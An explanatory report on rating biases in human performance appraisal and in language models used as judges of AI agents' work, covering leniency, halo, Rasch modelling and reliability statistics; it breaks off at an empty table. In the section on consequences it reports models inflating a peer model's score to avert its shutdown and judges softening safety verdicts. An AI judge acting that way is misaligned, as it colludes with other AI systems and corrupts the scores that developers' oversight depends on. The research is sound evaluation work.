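# Rating Biases When Language Models Appraise the Work of Other Agents

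## How people and models rate the work of others

Rating bias is a consistent, non-random error in the scores a rater gives. Psychologists have studied it in managers and other human raters for about a century. It is now also a concern for language models, the programs behind chatbots, because developers use them to score the work of AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. A language model that does this scoring is a model judge, and the agent whose work it scores is the worker agent. Most of the terms for a judge's possible errors come from research on performance appraisal in organisations.

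### The parts of an appraisal

A performance appraisal is a periodic, recorded judgement of how well an employee has done a job. The rater is usually the direct manager of the employee, who is called the ratee. The form splits the job into dimensions, such as teamwork or communication, and often breaks each dimension into smaller items. Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues describe one British system in *Uncertainty about Rater Variance and Small Dimension Effects Impact Reliability*. Its original scale ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree), and one item read "Gives ongoing and constructive performance-related feedback". Some employers use the scores to set pay or choose whom to promote, while others use them only to advise the ratee.

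Employers rely on judgement because few jobs produce something they can easily count, and counting the wrong thing does damage. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) gives examples. Division managers at the food company Heinz received bonuses only if earnings rose from the previous year, so they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Sears paid its car mechanics according to the profit on repairs customers authorised, and the mechanics talked customers into repairs they did not need.

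Baker and his co-authors modelled the problem. In their model, a worker's effort raises both the chance of a real contribution to the firm, which no court could verify, and the chance of a good result on a measurable proxy. On some days effort helps the contribution but barely affects the proxy, and on others a little effort affects the proxy a great deal. Let μ be the effect on the proxy relative to the effect on the contribution, with an average of 1. If the firm can pay only on the proxy, its best bonus is 1/(1 + var μ), where a bonus of 1 would be right for a perfect measure. With a variance of 1, the firm should halve the bonus and accept weaker incentives. Many firms instead supplement the proxy with a manager's judgement. At Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment, workers earned piece rates, but in a typical year half their pay came from a bonus that depended on management's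 view of their cooperation, innovation and dependability.

The work of worker agents is also hard to rate. An agent that repairs a program can pass every test and still leave code that nobody can maintain. There may be no test for a research summary or a piece of advice.

### Five errors and three employees

Suppose a manager rates Ana, Ben and Carla on a five-point scale, and a perfectly informed observer would give them 4, 3 and 2. The observer's scores are the reference standard for checking a rater's accuracy.

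A lenient manager gives three employees scores of 5, 4 and 3, and a severe one gives them 3, 2 and 1. Winston-Salem State University's *Rater Bias* defines leniency and severity as consistently rating employees higher, or lower, than they deserve. Both managers rank the three correctly, so either could pick out the best employee. But if employees need a 3 to keep their jobs, the lenient manager keeps Carla, who got a 3 but should have failed, and the severe one dismisses Ben, who got a 2 but should have passed. Central tendency, the bunching of scores near the middle, has nearly the opposite effect. A manager who gives all three a 3 gets their average exactly right but no longer ranks them.

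Halo error appears only when a form has several dimensions. Suppose Ana deserves 5 for technical skill, 2 for punctuality and 3 for cooperation, but her manager gives her 5, 4 and 5 because her skill has influenced his view of qualities that have little to do with it. Similar scores across a form do not prove halo error. Texas Wesleyan University's *Performance Appraisal Part 2* distinguishes it from "true halo", in which an employee really is good at everything.

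The last of the five is similarity bias. Carla went to the manager's old university and works in the manager's style, so she gets a 4 instead of the 2 she deserves, while Ana and Ben get the 4 and 3 they deserve. Dartmouth's *Common Rater Errors* calls this the similar-to-me effect and defines it by perceived similarity, which need not be real. The guide also warns that raters are usually unaware of making such errors.

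Even a manager who wants to be accurate can inflate and bunch scores, as Golman and Bhatia (2012) show in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*. In their model the true competence of employees follows a bell curve with mean m and variance θ². The manager sees only a noisy signal y of each person's competence, with error variance σ², and minds underrating someone λ times as much as overrating them by the same amount. The manager's preferred rating is then

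rating = m + (y − m) · θ²/(θ² + σ²) + k

The middle term pulls every score towards the average, because a sensible observer attributes part of any striking performance to luck. The constant k is positive whenever λ is above 1, and it grows with the noise and with λ. Golman and Bhatia work through a case with m = 50, θ = 8, σ = 6 and λ = 6, in which one employee's performance looks like a 60 and another's like a 40. The manager's best estimates are 56.4 and 43.6, but the manager adds 5.1 to each for safety and writes down 61.5 and 48.7. The weaker employee's rating is therefore 8.7 points above the observed performance, while the stronger employee's is only 1.5 points above. In this model, noisy evidence is enough to make ratings bunch together, but ratings are inflated only if the rater also dislikes one kind of mistake more than the other.

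### How much of a rating belongs to the rater

When several people rate the same employees, researchers can divide the variation in the scores into parts due to the employee, the rater, and chance. Raters agree that some employees are better, which is the employee's part. The rater's part appears when one person's scores on different dimensions rise and fall together but other people's scores do not move with them.

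The best-known attempt to divide the variation in ratings by source is *Understanding the latent structure of job performance ratings* (Scullen, Mount and Goff, 2000). The study covered two sets of managers, one of 2,350 people and one of 2,142. Two bosses, two peers and two subordinates rated each manager on three dimensions, and the managers also rated themselves. The raters' individual tendencies accounted for 62% of the variation in the first set and 53% in the second. This was more than twice as much as the ratees' performance, general and on specific dimensions together, which accounted for 21% and 25%. Random error accounted for 11% and 18%.

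A simpler approach is to measure how well two raters agree. The usual statistic, interrater reliability, is the correlation between two raters' scores for the same people. A value of 1 means the scores move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996), in *Comparative analysis of the reliability of job performance ratings*, pooled earlier studies and found a reliability of .52 for supervisors' ratings of overall performance. Peers apparently agreed less. On the standard interpretation, two supervisors' scores share about half their variation.

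Newer estimates of interrater reliability are higher. Speer, Delacruz and colleagues (2023), in *Meta-analytical estimates of interrater reliability for direct supervisor performance ratings*, kept only the 22 samples in which both raters directly supervised the employee, and found a reliability of .65. *An Updated Meta-Analysis of the Interrater Reliability of Supervisory Performance Ratings* (2024) gives the same overall figure from 132 samples, with .57 for managerial jobs and .68 for others, and recommends no longer quoting one average for all jobs. Reliability also varies with the purpose of the ratings. Salgado and Moscoso (2019) found .61 for ratings that researchers collected and .45 for ratings that employers collected for administrative use. Speer's team found a smaller gap in the same direction, .67 against .60. A likely reason is that raters consider more than accuracy when a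 score affects someone's pay.

Researchers also dispute whether the rater's share is all error. Two supervisors may disagree because one sees the employee with clients and the other sees them running a warehouse, and the employee may really be better at one than the other. Jackson and colleagues tested how much this could matter. In two samples rated by supervisors, of 392 and 342 ratees, rater-related effects explained more than 49% of the variation, while the separate performance dimensions explained between 1% and 11%. The researchers then used a figure from assessment centres, where trained assessors watch candidates go through several exercises. Between 34% and 38% of the variation in those scores reflects real differences in how people do from one exercise to the next. If a similar share of the supervisors' rater effect is legitimate, the reliability of their ratings rises considerably.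 Jackson and colleagues accept that applying this figure to offices is a guess, but it makes it hard to treat every disagreement as a mistake.

An earlier analysis of the same data casts more doubt on the 2000 result. In *The Implications of Unconfounding Multisource Performance Ratings*, Jackson, Michaelides and colleagues note that Scullen's team used a statistical method that other researchers have since found misleading. When they separated the effect of a rater's role (boss, peer, subordinate) from that of the individual, individual rater effects in one sample fell to 17% of the variation in dimension scores, and to 9% after averaging over raters in the same role. Role accounted for much of the rest, between 31% and 58% across the two samples. The 62% is therefore best treated as an upper estimate that depends on the method. The agreement studies are stronger evidence, and they imply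 that between a third and a half of the variation in one supervisor's scores would not reappear in a second supervisor's.

### How a model judge works

*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) represents the rating procedure as a function, R = P(X, C), where P is the language model, X is the work to be rated, C is the context the developer supplies, and R is the verdict.

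Suppose a worker agent is asked to find out why an online shop charges some customers twice, and to fix it. Its trajectory is the full record of its steps, tool calls, messages and final answer. The developer puts the task description and the trajectory into the judge's prompt, along with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria. Here the criteria might be whether the fix stops the double charge, whether the agent checked the fix, and whether its final message describes the changes truthfully. The prompt may also contain a few examples of past work with the scores they deserved. These examples influence the verdict but don't change the model's parameters, so nothing carries over to the next case unless the developer supplies it again.

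The model then generates its verdict as text. In Al Masoud and colleagues' formal account, it scores each possible verdict, given the work and the context, and outputs the one with the highest score. A "4 out of 5" is therefore the continuation that best fits the prompt, and a small change in the prompt can produce a different rating. Ordinary software extracts the number and may combine several runs into one result.

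A judge that receives one piece of work can return a score or a pass or fail verdict, often with written reasons. It can state a preference between two pieces, and with more it can rank them or select the best. The format affects which errors can occur. A judge that only chooses between two answers cannot be lenient, because it gives no absolute rating to inflate, but the order in which the prompt presents the answers can sway its choice, whatever their quality. Pass or fail verdicts cannot bunch in the middle of the scale, because there is no middle, but a lenient judge can still pass work that should fail.

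What the errors cost depends on where the verdict goes:

- In a benchmark, a standard set of tasks for comparing AI systems, a judge that is equally generous to every system raises all the scores and leaves the ranking alone. Favouritism towards one system does not.
- In training, the verdict can serve as the reward, the number that the training procedure pushes the worker agent to increase. Any fault that the judge overlooks then becomes something the agent may learn to repeat.
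- In a release decision, a developer compares scores with a threshold before making a system available, so even a uniform shift matters.
- Inside a team of agents, a judge may check one agent's output before another builds on it, and a wrong pass sends the mistake down the line.

### Where a judge is unlike a manager

A language model judging another agent's work does not have to face that agent afterwards, and its own standing does not rise when its subordinates look good. Golman and Bhatia's model attributes the preference for errors in the employee's favour to sympathy, a wish not to discourage the employee, or a wish to avoid conflict, and none of these motives obviously applies to a language model. This is only a weak reason to doubt that language models inherit human leniency, because developers train them on human writing and human approval, which could make their verdicts generous.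 Golman and Bhatia's model also explains why ratings bunch together, and that explanation requires only noisy evidence, which a judge reading a long trajectory may well have.

A manager can let last year's impression of an employee affect this year's rating, an error that Winston-Salem State University lists as spillover bias. A model judge starts each case from its prompt, so it can make this error only if the developer includes the agent's earlier scores or history. The best defence of disagreement between supervisors is that they may have seen different sides of the same employee. That defence does not apply to two model judges given the same trajectory and rubric, so when their scores differ, at least one is wrong or the rubric is vague.

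The largest difference is that a developer can copy a judge and run it again. In a company with two hundred managers, each manager's quirks differ, so they partly cancel out and show up as disagreement when two managers rate the same person. A developer who uses one model for every trajectory applies the same quirks thousands of times, with no second rater to reveal them. Averaging repeated scores from that model doesn't help much, because it reduces chance variation but not consistent bias. Human ratings suggest the gain might be small, since random error made up only 11% and 18% of the variation in Scullen and colleagues' data. Viswesvaran and colleagues found, in every comparison they made, that raters agreed with themselves better than with each other, so a judge that returns the same score ten times has shown only that it is consistent.

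Because a model judge can be rerun, a researcher can hold the trajectory fixed, change only the name of the agent that supposedly produced it, and compare the two scores. This experiment is nearly impossible with managers, who cannot forget an employee and then rate the same year of work under another name.

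## How a rater's errors are measured

Changing the name on a trajectory tests for one bias at a time. Researchers look for a judge's other errors by comparing its scores with a reference standard or with other raters' scores. Each comparison detects some errors and misses others.

### Rank and level

Suppose an expert and two model judges score five worker agents from 1 to 10, and the pass mark is 6.

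| Agent | Expert | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 5 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 9 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 6 |
| 4 | 6 | 2 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Average | 7 | 3 | 7 |

Judge A scores every agent four points lower than the expert does. Its Pearson correlation with the expert is still 1, because the formula subtracts each rater's average before comparing scores, which removes any constant shift. Judge B swaps two pairs of neighbouring agents in the ranking, so its correlation is only 0.8, although its scores are never more than a point off. A developer who chose Judge A for its higher correlation would fail all five agents, while Judge B correctly passes the four that deserve to pass. Real judges also differ in this way. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) found that twelve essay-scoring models differed in severity by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although their correlations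 with human scores all lay between .47 and .56.

The direct measure of leniency or severity is the average signed difference from the reference standard, which is −4 for Judge A and 0 for Judge B. The usual measure of bunching is the standard deviation of the scores. Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980), in *Rating the Ratings*, call any narrow spread of scores "restriction of range" and keep the term "central tendency" for scores that cluster at the midpoint of the scale. A judge that gives everyone an 8 or a 9 out of 10 shows restriction of range but not central tendency.

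Another common statistic, Cohen's kappa, counts exact matches between two raters and allows for the matches that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

On pass or fail verdicts, kappa is 0 for Judge A and 1 for Judge B. On the exact scores, it is −0.04 for A and 0 for B, because this basic version treats a one-point miss the same as a four-point miss. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) screens judges first by correlation and then by kappa, and calls a judge human-like if its average kappa is within one standard deviation of the human average, 0.801. Kappa can therefore expose a judge like A, but it doesn't show the error's direction or size.

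Even without a reference standard, a developer can find out whether judges differ only in severity or also in how they rank outputs. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 score the same 200 outputs on each of its measures. It reports both Krippendorff's alpha, which reflects agreement on the scores themselves, and Spearman's correlation, which reflects agreement only on their order. If the judges had differed only in severity, Spearman's correlation would have been much higher than alpha. The two were nearly identical, so where agreement was low, the judges disagreed about which outputs were better.

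### The many-facet Rasch model

Comparing averages works when every judge has scored the same agents. If one judge has seen mostly strong agents and another mostly weak ones, the averages mix severity with the quality of the work. The many-facet Rasch model separates them, provided the judges have some work in common. It adds a term for the rater to an older model for test and questionnaire answers, as Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)* sets out. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, apply it to model judges in this form:

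log[P(c+1)/P(c)] = quality − rater severity − dimension difficulty − threshold

P(c) is the probability that the rater gives the score c, and P(c+1) is the probability of the next score up. The left side is the natural logarithm of the odds between them. The four terms on the right share one scale:

- Quality is how good the piece of work is.
- Rater severity is how reluctant this rater is to give high scores to any work.
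- Dimension difficulty is how hard it is to score well on this dimension. Few agents may earn top marks for handling rare errors, while most earn them for clear formatting.
- The threshold belongs to the step between two scores. Going from 4 to 5 may take more than going from 2 to 3.

If a piece of work has a quality of 1 and the other terms are 0, the log-odds of the higher of the two scores are 1. The odds are then e¹, or about 2.72 to 1, and the chance of the higher score is 2.72/3.72 = 0.73. With a judge one unit more severe, the log-odds fall to 0 and the chance falls to 0.50. If the work were also one unit better, the chance would return to 0.73.

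Adding one unit to the quality of all the work and one unit to the severity of every judge changes none of the model's predicted scores. Researchers can therefore tell from ratings alone that one judge is harsher than another, but not that either is too harsh. If five judges were equally lenient, their ratings would look normal. To judge whether raters are too harsh or too lenient, researchers have to fix the zero point using outside data, usually human scores.

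The basic equation also uses one severity value for each judge across all dimensions and kinds of work. Researchers can test this assumption by adding a term for a particular judge on a particular dimension and checking whether it differs from zero.

### Nine models rating hate speech

Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, used the model to compare nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with human raters. They used 50,070 social media comments that 11,143 people had already rated on ten questions, ranging from the comment's sentiment to whether it calls for genocide. Here a higher score means a more hateful comment, so a severe rater is less likely to call a comment hateful.

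The researchers first built a scale from the language models' ratings alone. It ranked the comments in nearly the same order as the human scale, with a Spearman correlation of 0.916. When the researchers fixed the zero point with the human ratings, they found that all nine models flagged comments more readily than the median person, which a developer checking only for agreement might have missed. In a wider set of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag less readily (r = .52).

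The models' severity also varied by question, differing significantly from a model's general severity in 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question. All nine models flagged comments more readily than expected on the overall question of whether a comment was hate speech. They mostly flagged comments less readily than expected on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, apparently because they read those questions more literally than people do. These errors run in opposite directions, so a single correction for severity could not fix both.

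On a working five-point scale, each step up should be harder than the one before. If the step from 3 to 4 is easier than the step from 2 to 3, a score of 3 is not the most likely at any level of quality, and the category serves little purpose. The models' thresholds, which measure how hard each step is, were out of order on the dehumanisation, violence and genocide questions, even though the models agreed well with each other on most questions (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.758 for violence).

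Two further tests measured the effects of question order and of the group a comment targeted, neither of which should matter. Reversing the order of the questions made four of the nine models significantly less likely to flag comments: Grok 4.1, MiniMax M2.5, GPT-OSS 120B and Llama 3.3 70B. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the more hateful of two adjacent answers fell by a factor of 1.84. The targeted group changed the models' severity in 82 of 126 combinations of model and group. All nine models flagged comments about Muslims more readily than their general severity predicted, and they generally flagged comments about gay people less readily.

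These results measure distance from human raters, who may be wrong, and the work rated was written by humans rather than agents. But the method applies directly to agents' work, and the study makes a good case for using it because the ratings showed a difference in level, a faulty scale and sensitivity to the order of the questions despite a correlation above 0.9.

### Residual halo

A fitted Rasch model predicts the score each judge will give each piece of work on each dimension. The residual is the actual score minus the prediction. Suppose the model predicts that a judge will give an agent 3.2 for correctness and 3.4 for clarity, and the judge gives 4 for both. The residuals are +0.8 and +0.6. For another agent, the model predicts 3.9 and 3.7, the judge gives 3 for both, and the residuals are −0.9 and −0.7. If the two residuals keep rising and falling together over many agents, something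 other than the work's quality, the judge's severity and the dimension's difficulty is affecting both scores.

The correlation between such residuals is residual halo. When there are more than two dimensions, Sunkavalli averages this correlation over every pair, and warns against comparing the result across studies, since the same human raters showed residual halo of .00 to .26 in one fit of the model and .36 to .59 in another. True halo can produce the same pattern as a judge's error. Balzer and Sulsky (1992), in *Halo and Performance Appraisal Research*, found no agreed definition of halo, so a halo figure means little unless the researchers give the formula.

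Cong and colleagues also averaged the absolute size of the residuals over all the raters in a group, to find the cases where scores stayed far from the prediction. Their judges were 17 small open-weight models, with at most 14 billion parameters, which scored 1,600 summaries of news articles for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. The larger models and the expert raters agreed fairly well on summary quality (a correlation of .688) but hardly at all on which cases were hard to judge (.092). Across the full panels, the models had most trouble with consistency, which requires checking a summary against its source, while people had most trouble with coherence. A developer who sends human reviewers only the cases that people find difficult would miss many of the cases where models go wrong.

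### Variance components

Scullen and colleagues separated the variation in scores by source for managers, and the same method works for model judges. If the expert and Judge A in the toy table are treated as two raters from a larger pool, the variance between agents is 2.5 and the variance between raters is 8. The interaction, which would be above 0 if the raters ordered the agents differently, is 0. A developer who needs only a ranking can ignore the variance between raters, so the reliability of one rater's scores is 2.5/2.5 = 1. If the absolute scores matter, that variance counts as error, and reliability falls to 2.5/(2.5 + 8) = 0.24.

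*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) extends the calculation to designs that vary both the model and the wording of the prompt. The model and the wording each have a component for general severity, which shifts every score, and an interaction component, which changes how the pieces of work rank. Rerunning one prompt on one model does not reveal either component. New wording counts as another prompt only if it asks for the same thing. A prompt with an added criterion is a different instrument, so a change in its scores is not evidence of unreliability.

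### Pass or fail verdicts

For pass or fail verdicts, two rates replace the average difference. The false acceptance rate is the share of unsuccessful work that the judge passes, and the false rejection rate is the share of successful work that it fails. Suppose 60 of 100 trajectories succeeded and 40 failed. A judge that passes 57 of the successes and 12 of the failures has a false rejection rate of 5% and a false acceptance rate of 30%. Its errors are mostly false acceptances, yet it is right on 85 of the 100 trajectories, the same number as a judge that rejects 15 successes and accepts no failures.

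The consequences also depend on how often the agents fail. If only 10 of 100 trajectories succeed, the first judge will pass 9 or 10 of them along with 27 failures, so about three quarters of what it passes will have failed.

A judge's error rates may differ from one worker agent to another. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined judges that graded other models' answers by comparing them with their own. Such a judge accepts a wrong answer whenever it has made the same mistake. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider or family, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The paper advises checking error rates against ground truth for each pairing of judge and worker.

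### Why low error scores do not prove accuracy

Personnel psychologists often could not check ratings against true performance, so they looked for signs of error in the ratings themselves. A high average suggested leniency, similar scores across dimensions suggested halo, and a narrow spread suggested restriction of range. Saal and colleagues reviewed more than 20 articles from 1975 to 1977 and found four ways of calculating halo and three of calculating leniency. The most popular test of leniency compared the average rating with the midpoint of the scale. This test is sound only if the average ratee is mediocre. A high average for strength would be accurate for a group of weight lifters, and employers use selection and training to keep their average employee from being mediocre.

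Different indices could also lead to opposite conclusions about the same ratings. Saal and his co-authors describe a study in which police sergeants rated their subordinates on two kinds of form. One form showed less halo when it was measured by correlations between dimensions, and the other showed less when it was measured by the spread of each officer's scores. A third method found no difference. Similarly, one form showed less leniency by the average rating, and the other by the skew of the ratings.

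In *Rater Errors and Rating Accuracy*, Murphy and Balzer (1989) pooled ten studies, with a combined sample of 1,096, that had measured both rating errors and accuracy against a standard. The average correlation between errors and accuracy was .05, and they found no conditions under which the error indices usefully indicated accuracy. In one laboratory experiment, *Rating Delay and Rating Outcomes in Laboratory-based Performance Evaluations*, ratings with more observed halo were more accurate on two measures.

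A judge that picked every score at random, evenly across the scale, would show no leniency, halo or restriction of range, but its scores would be worthless. Agreement between raters does not guarantee accuracy either, because raters can share a bias. This objection applies to indices that researchers calculate from ratings alone. It does not apply to Judge A's average difference of −4, which comes from a comparison with the expert.

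### Building a reference standard

Some agent tasks have a software test or the final state of a database as their reference standard, but for others people have to construct one. *Individual Differences Correlates of Accuracy in Evaluating Others' Performance Effectiveness* (Borman, 1979) describes an unusually careful attempt. Researchers wrote 16 scripts, eight showing a manager with a difficult subordinate and eight showing a recruiter with a candidate, and designed each to display set levels of performance on six or seven dimensions. Actors performed the scripts on video. Fourteen experts studied the scripts and then rated the performances, and their average ratings became the "true scores". The median correlation between these scores and the levels the scriptwriters had intended was .91 across the individual dimensions, though the correlation for one dimension was only .42.

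Researchers with true scores must still decide what to count as accuracy. Borman uses psychologist Lee Cronbach's division of a rater's error into four parts. Elevation concerns the overall average, differential elevation concerns each ratee's average across the dimensions, and stereotype accuracy concerns the average on each dimension across ratees. Differential accuracy concerns how well the rater tells ratees apart within each dimension. Borman argues that only differential accuracy usually matters, because users of ratings want to know who is better than whom. Judge A would be flawless on that measure. The argument holds for picking the best agent from a group, but it fails whenever a score has to meet a threshold.

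In *Consistency of Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, Borman (1977) had 146 students rate both the managers and the recruiters in the same videotapes to see how far a rater's errors carry over from one job to another. Students who showed halo or a narrow range on one job tended to show it on the other, but leniency did not reliably carry over. If model judges behave similarly, a developer who has measured a judge's severity on coding tasks should measure it again before using the judge on research summaries.

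### Reliability coefficients that describe the test

Reference standards are expensive, so developers may be tempted to use statistics from educational testing that don't require one. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, tested three of these statistics on a case with known answers. Each science question had a checklist of ten facts, and Zhu constructed 210 short answers that each contained a random subset of their question's ten. Zhu then asked Claude Haiku 4.5 which of the ten facts were present in each answer. The judge returned usable verdicts on 180 answers and was wrong on 4.72% of the individual facts.

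The first statistic, KR-20, measures whether the items on a checklist tend to go together:

KR-20 = K/(K − 1) × (1 − Σp(1 − p)/s²)

In the formula for KR-20, K is the number of items, p is the share of answers credited with an item, and s² is the variance of the total scores. KR-20 came to 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones, so a perfect judge would have looked no more reliable. The match is partly a coincidence, because the judge's errors happened to cluster in a way that raised the figure. But the formula has no term for the judge. In a simulation that held the judge's error rate at 4.72%, Zhu moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 just by changing how much the answers varied in quality.

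The other two statistics do not measure the chance of a correct pass or fail decision, although they look more like it. At pass marks from four to seven facts, the judge's decisions were right between 90% and 96% of the time, but its dependability index, which compares squared distances from the pass mark, was only 0.52 to 0.74. For the correct verdicts, the index was 0.54 to 0.68, while a measure of accuracy would have been 1. Livingston–Lewis accuracy was 0.75 to 0.85 for the correct verdicts, because it estimates whether an answer would pass again with a different sample of facts on the checklist.

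Zhu recommends also calculating any such coefficient on the correct verdicts, so that readers can see what a perfect judge would have scored. Claims about the judge itself require either correct verdicts or a study that varies the wording of the prompt. Compared with the correct verdicts here, the judge accepted 10.4% of the absent facts and rejected 0.1% of those present. None of the three coefficients had revealed this clear leniency. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the judge's 85 mistakes, so a developer would know which lines to rewrite first.

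## Generous, harsh and bunched scores

Zhu's checklist judge was lenient, but it only had to answer yes or no. On a graded scale, a rater also has to decide how good work must be to earn a 4 instead of a 3, and most rating forms leave much of that decision to the rater. Managers tend to decide in the employee's favour. Model judges can be too generous or too harsh, and the same model can be generous on one task and harsh on another.

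### How managers use the scale

*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) compares several published rating distributions from companies with five-point scales. Managers at these companies rarely give either of the two lowest grades. The most common grade is the middle one or the one above it, and many more employees score above the middle than below it.

Such figures do not prove leniency, since careful hiring could also produce them. Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers tell some raters that their scores will affect pay, promotion or retention, and tell others that the scores are for research or for the employee's development. *Where all the Children are Above Average* (Jawahar and Williams, 1998) pooled 22 such studies with a total sample of 57,775. Scores were .25 standard deviations higher when they were meant for decisions about pay, promotion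 or retention, or .32 higher after correcting for the unreliability of ratings. A rise of .32 would move an employee from the median to about the 63rd percentile.

Three studies supplied 92% of the sample, so Jawahar and Williams gave every study equal weight. The effect varied widely between studies. It was .50 among practising managers and .22 among students. It was .41 in real organisations and .09 in laboratories, although only six studies were done in laboratories. Jawahar and Williams explain the pattern by what a manager stands to gain or lose. A low score can lead to an unpleasant conversation and deny a pay rise to someone the manager must keep working with. A high score can reward loyalty or encourage a weak performer. Managers also sometimes mark down a rebellious subordinate who has done good work.

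A model judge has no such relationship with the agent it rates and, like many laboratory raters, works from a record. On this evidence alone, one would expect the purpose of an appraisal to have little effect on the judge's scores.

### Chief executives and job applications

Rilke and Sliwka tested whether GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, reproduces the human pattern. They first asked it to rate the 2024 performance of the chief executive of every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). The prompt gave only the executive's name and company, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in training. About 60% of the executives got a 3, almost none got a 1, and the average was 3.41.

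Nobody knows how many chief executives really exceeded expectations, so these scores cannot show a bias. The researchers redefined the grades so that a 5 meant the best fifth of S&P 500 chief executives, a 4 the next fifth, and so on down to a 1 for the worst fifth. Each grade should then contain 20% of the executives. GPT-5-mini put only one person (0.2%) in the bottom fifth and 3.4% in the fifth above it. The average grade rose to 3.57, above the correct average of 3. Poor information could explain why a judge avoids both ends of a scale, as Golman and Bhatia's model shows, but not why it avoids the bottom so much more than the top.

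People spread their ratings more, and rate more accurately, when they compare several employees at once. When Rilke and Sliwka had the model rate executives in groups of three or five, its scores also spread out, but mostly upwards, and the averages rose by 0.1 to 0.2 points. Even in groups of five, only 0.8% of the executives landed in the bottom fifth.

The researchers next had GPT-5-mini write short applications for three entry-level jobs, each intended to match one of five quality levels, from the bottom 20% of applications to the top 20%. A separate run of the model rated the applications without seeing the intended levels. On the ordinary scale, applications from the lowest level mostly got a 2 or a 3, and those from the next level mostly got a 3 or a 4. The model rated strong applications more accurately.

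This time joint rating lowered the scores. In groups of five, the average fell by 0.27 points on the ordinary scale and by 0.49 on the scale of fifths, where the model now put close to 20% of applications in each grade. Rilke and Sliwka conclude that comparison counteracts whichever bias is initially stronger, since it moved executives' scores away from the middle and lowered applications' high scores. Two cases are thin support for a general rule, but accuracy clearly improved. On the ordinary scale, the average gap between an application's score and its intended level shrank from 0.75 to 0.51 points.

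Prescribing the distribution of scores, as some companies do when they tell managers what share of staff to put in each grade, improved accuracy much less. The model's scores moved towards the prescribed distribution, but the average gap between score and intended level hardly changed. A judge can put the right number of applications in every grade and still choose the wrong ones. The intended levels are also an imperfect standard, because GPT-5-mini may not have written applications as poor as the researchers asked for. If so, some of the scores that seemed lenient were accurate.

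### A bonus that moved only the human ratings

For work with a measurable result, Rilke and Sliwka reused an experiment that Kusterer and Sliwka (2024) had reported in *Social Preferences and the Informativeness of Subjective Performance Evaluations*. Online workers typed out the text in hard-to-read images, on ten pages of ten images each, with a time limit that varied by page. Each supervisor saw a worker's result on one randomly chosen page, along with figures on how workers in general had done. The supervisor then rated the worker from 0 to 100 by estimating the percentage the worker had got right over all ten pages. Some supervisors learned that the worker would receive $1 plus 2 cents per rating point.

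The bonus raised human ratings by 9.7 points for the same page result, which was worth about 19 cents to the worker. GPT-5-mini received the same instructions and information, and the mention of a bonus changed its ratings by less than 0.1 points. The model's ratings followed this line almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × (percentage correct on the page seen)

The average worker got 42.5% right, and the line gives that worker a score of 42.5. It gives 36 to a worker with three images right out of ten and 57 to one with seven. This is the pull towards the average in Golman and Bhatia's formula with the constant k at 0, so the bunching of these scores is justified. Without a bonus, human supervisors followed a similar line on average, rating the same two workers about 35 and 58. The bonus raised those ratings to 45 and 68.

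However, individual supervisors differed widely. The page result and the bonus together explained 27% of the variation in human ratings and 99% in the model's. On average, the model's estimates were closer to the truth by 8.9 points without the bonus and 12.6 points with it.

The wording of the scale still mattered. When the researchers asked for a grade from unsatisfactory to outstanding, GPT-5-mini gave 56.5% of the workers the middle grade. When they asked which fifth of the group each worker belonged in, the leniency and the bunching both disappeared, even though the model rated the workers one at a time. The model had enough information to place a worker among the others, and the scale of fifths used that place as the grade. The ordinary labels don't specify how far above average a worker must be to exceed expectations.

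Kindness may not fully explain why the human supervisors gave generous ratings. Kusterer and Sliwka found that the more prosocial supervisors were more diligent and more accurate, although the researchers had expected them to be more lenient when a bonus depended on the rating. Rewarding supervisors for accuracy reduced leniency.

### When a model's future depends on the score

The bonus experiment tested one model on a task close to arithmetic, with a small payment to a person at stake. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) tested judgements with more room for interpretation. Three open-weight models labelled the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe, with and without being told what the scores would mean for the model under review. On one safety benchmark, this information made most of the verdicts more lenient, by a few percentage points on average. On another,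 the shifts were smaller and went both ways. Verdicts on borderline responses changed the most.

Sympathy is not an obvious explanation, because verdicts also tended to soften when the stated consequence of high scores was a wide release of the model, which is a reason for greater care. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports a stronger effect, in which some models raised a peer model's score when a low one meant its shutdown. This was part of a wider pattern of models protecting one another. The result for GPT-5-mini therefore does not show that model judges in general ignore what happens to the model being rated.

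### Twelve judges marking student essays

The clearest evidence of harshness comes from Sunkavalli's August 2026 audit of essay scoring. Sunkavalli fixed the hypotheses and methods of analysis before collecting the scores. Twelve models scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for Brazil's national secondary-school exam. Each model scored every essay three times on the exam's five official criteria, giving a total between 0 and 1,000 each time. Only eleven of the models also scored 1,400 English student essays, because the provider had by then withdrawn access to Claude Sonnet 4.

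The table gives each judge's average distance from the human scores as a percentage of the score range. The English figures are averages over four sets of essays.

| Judge | Portuguese essays | English essays |
|---|---|---|
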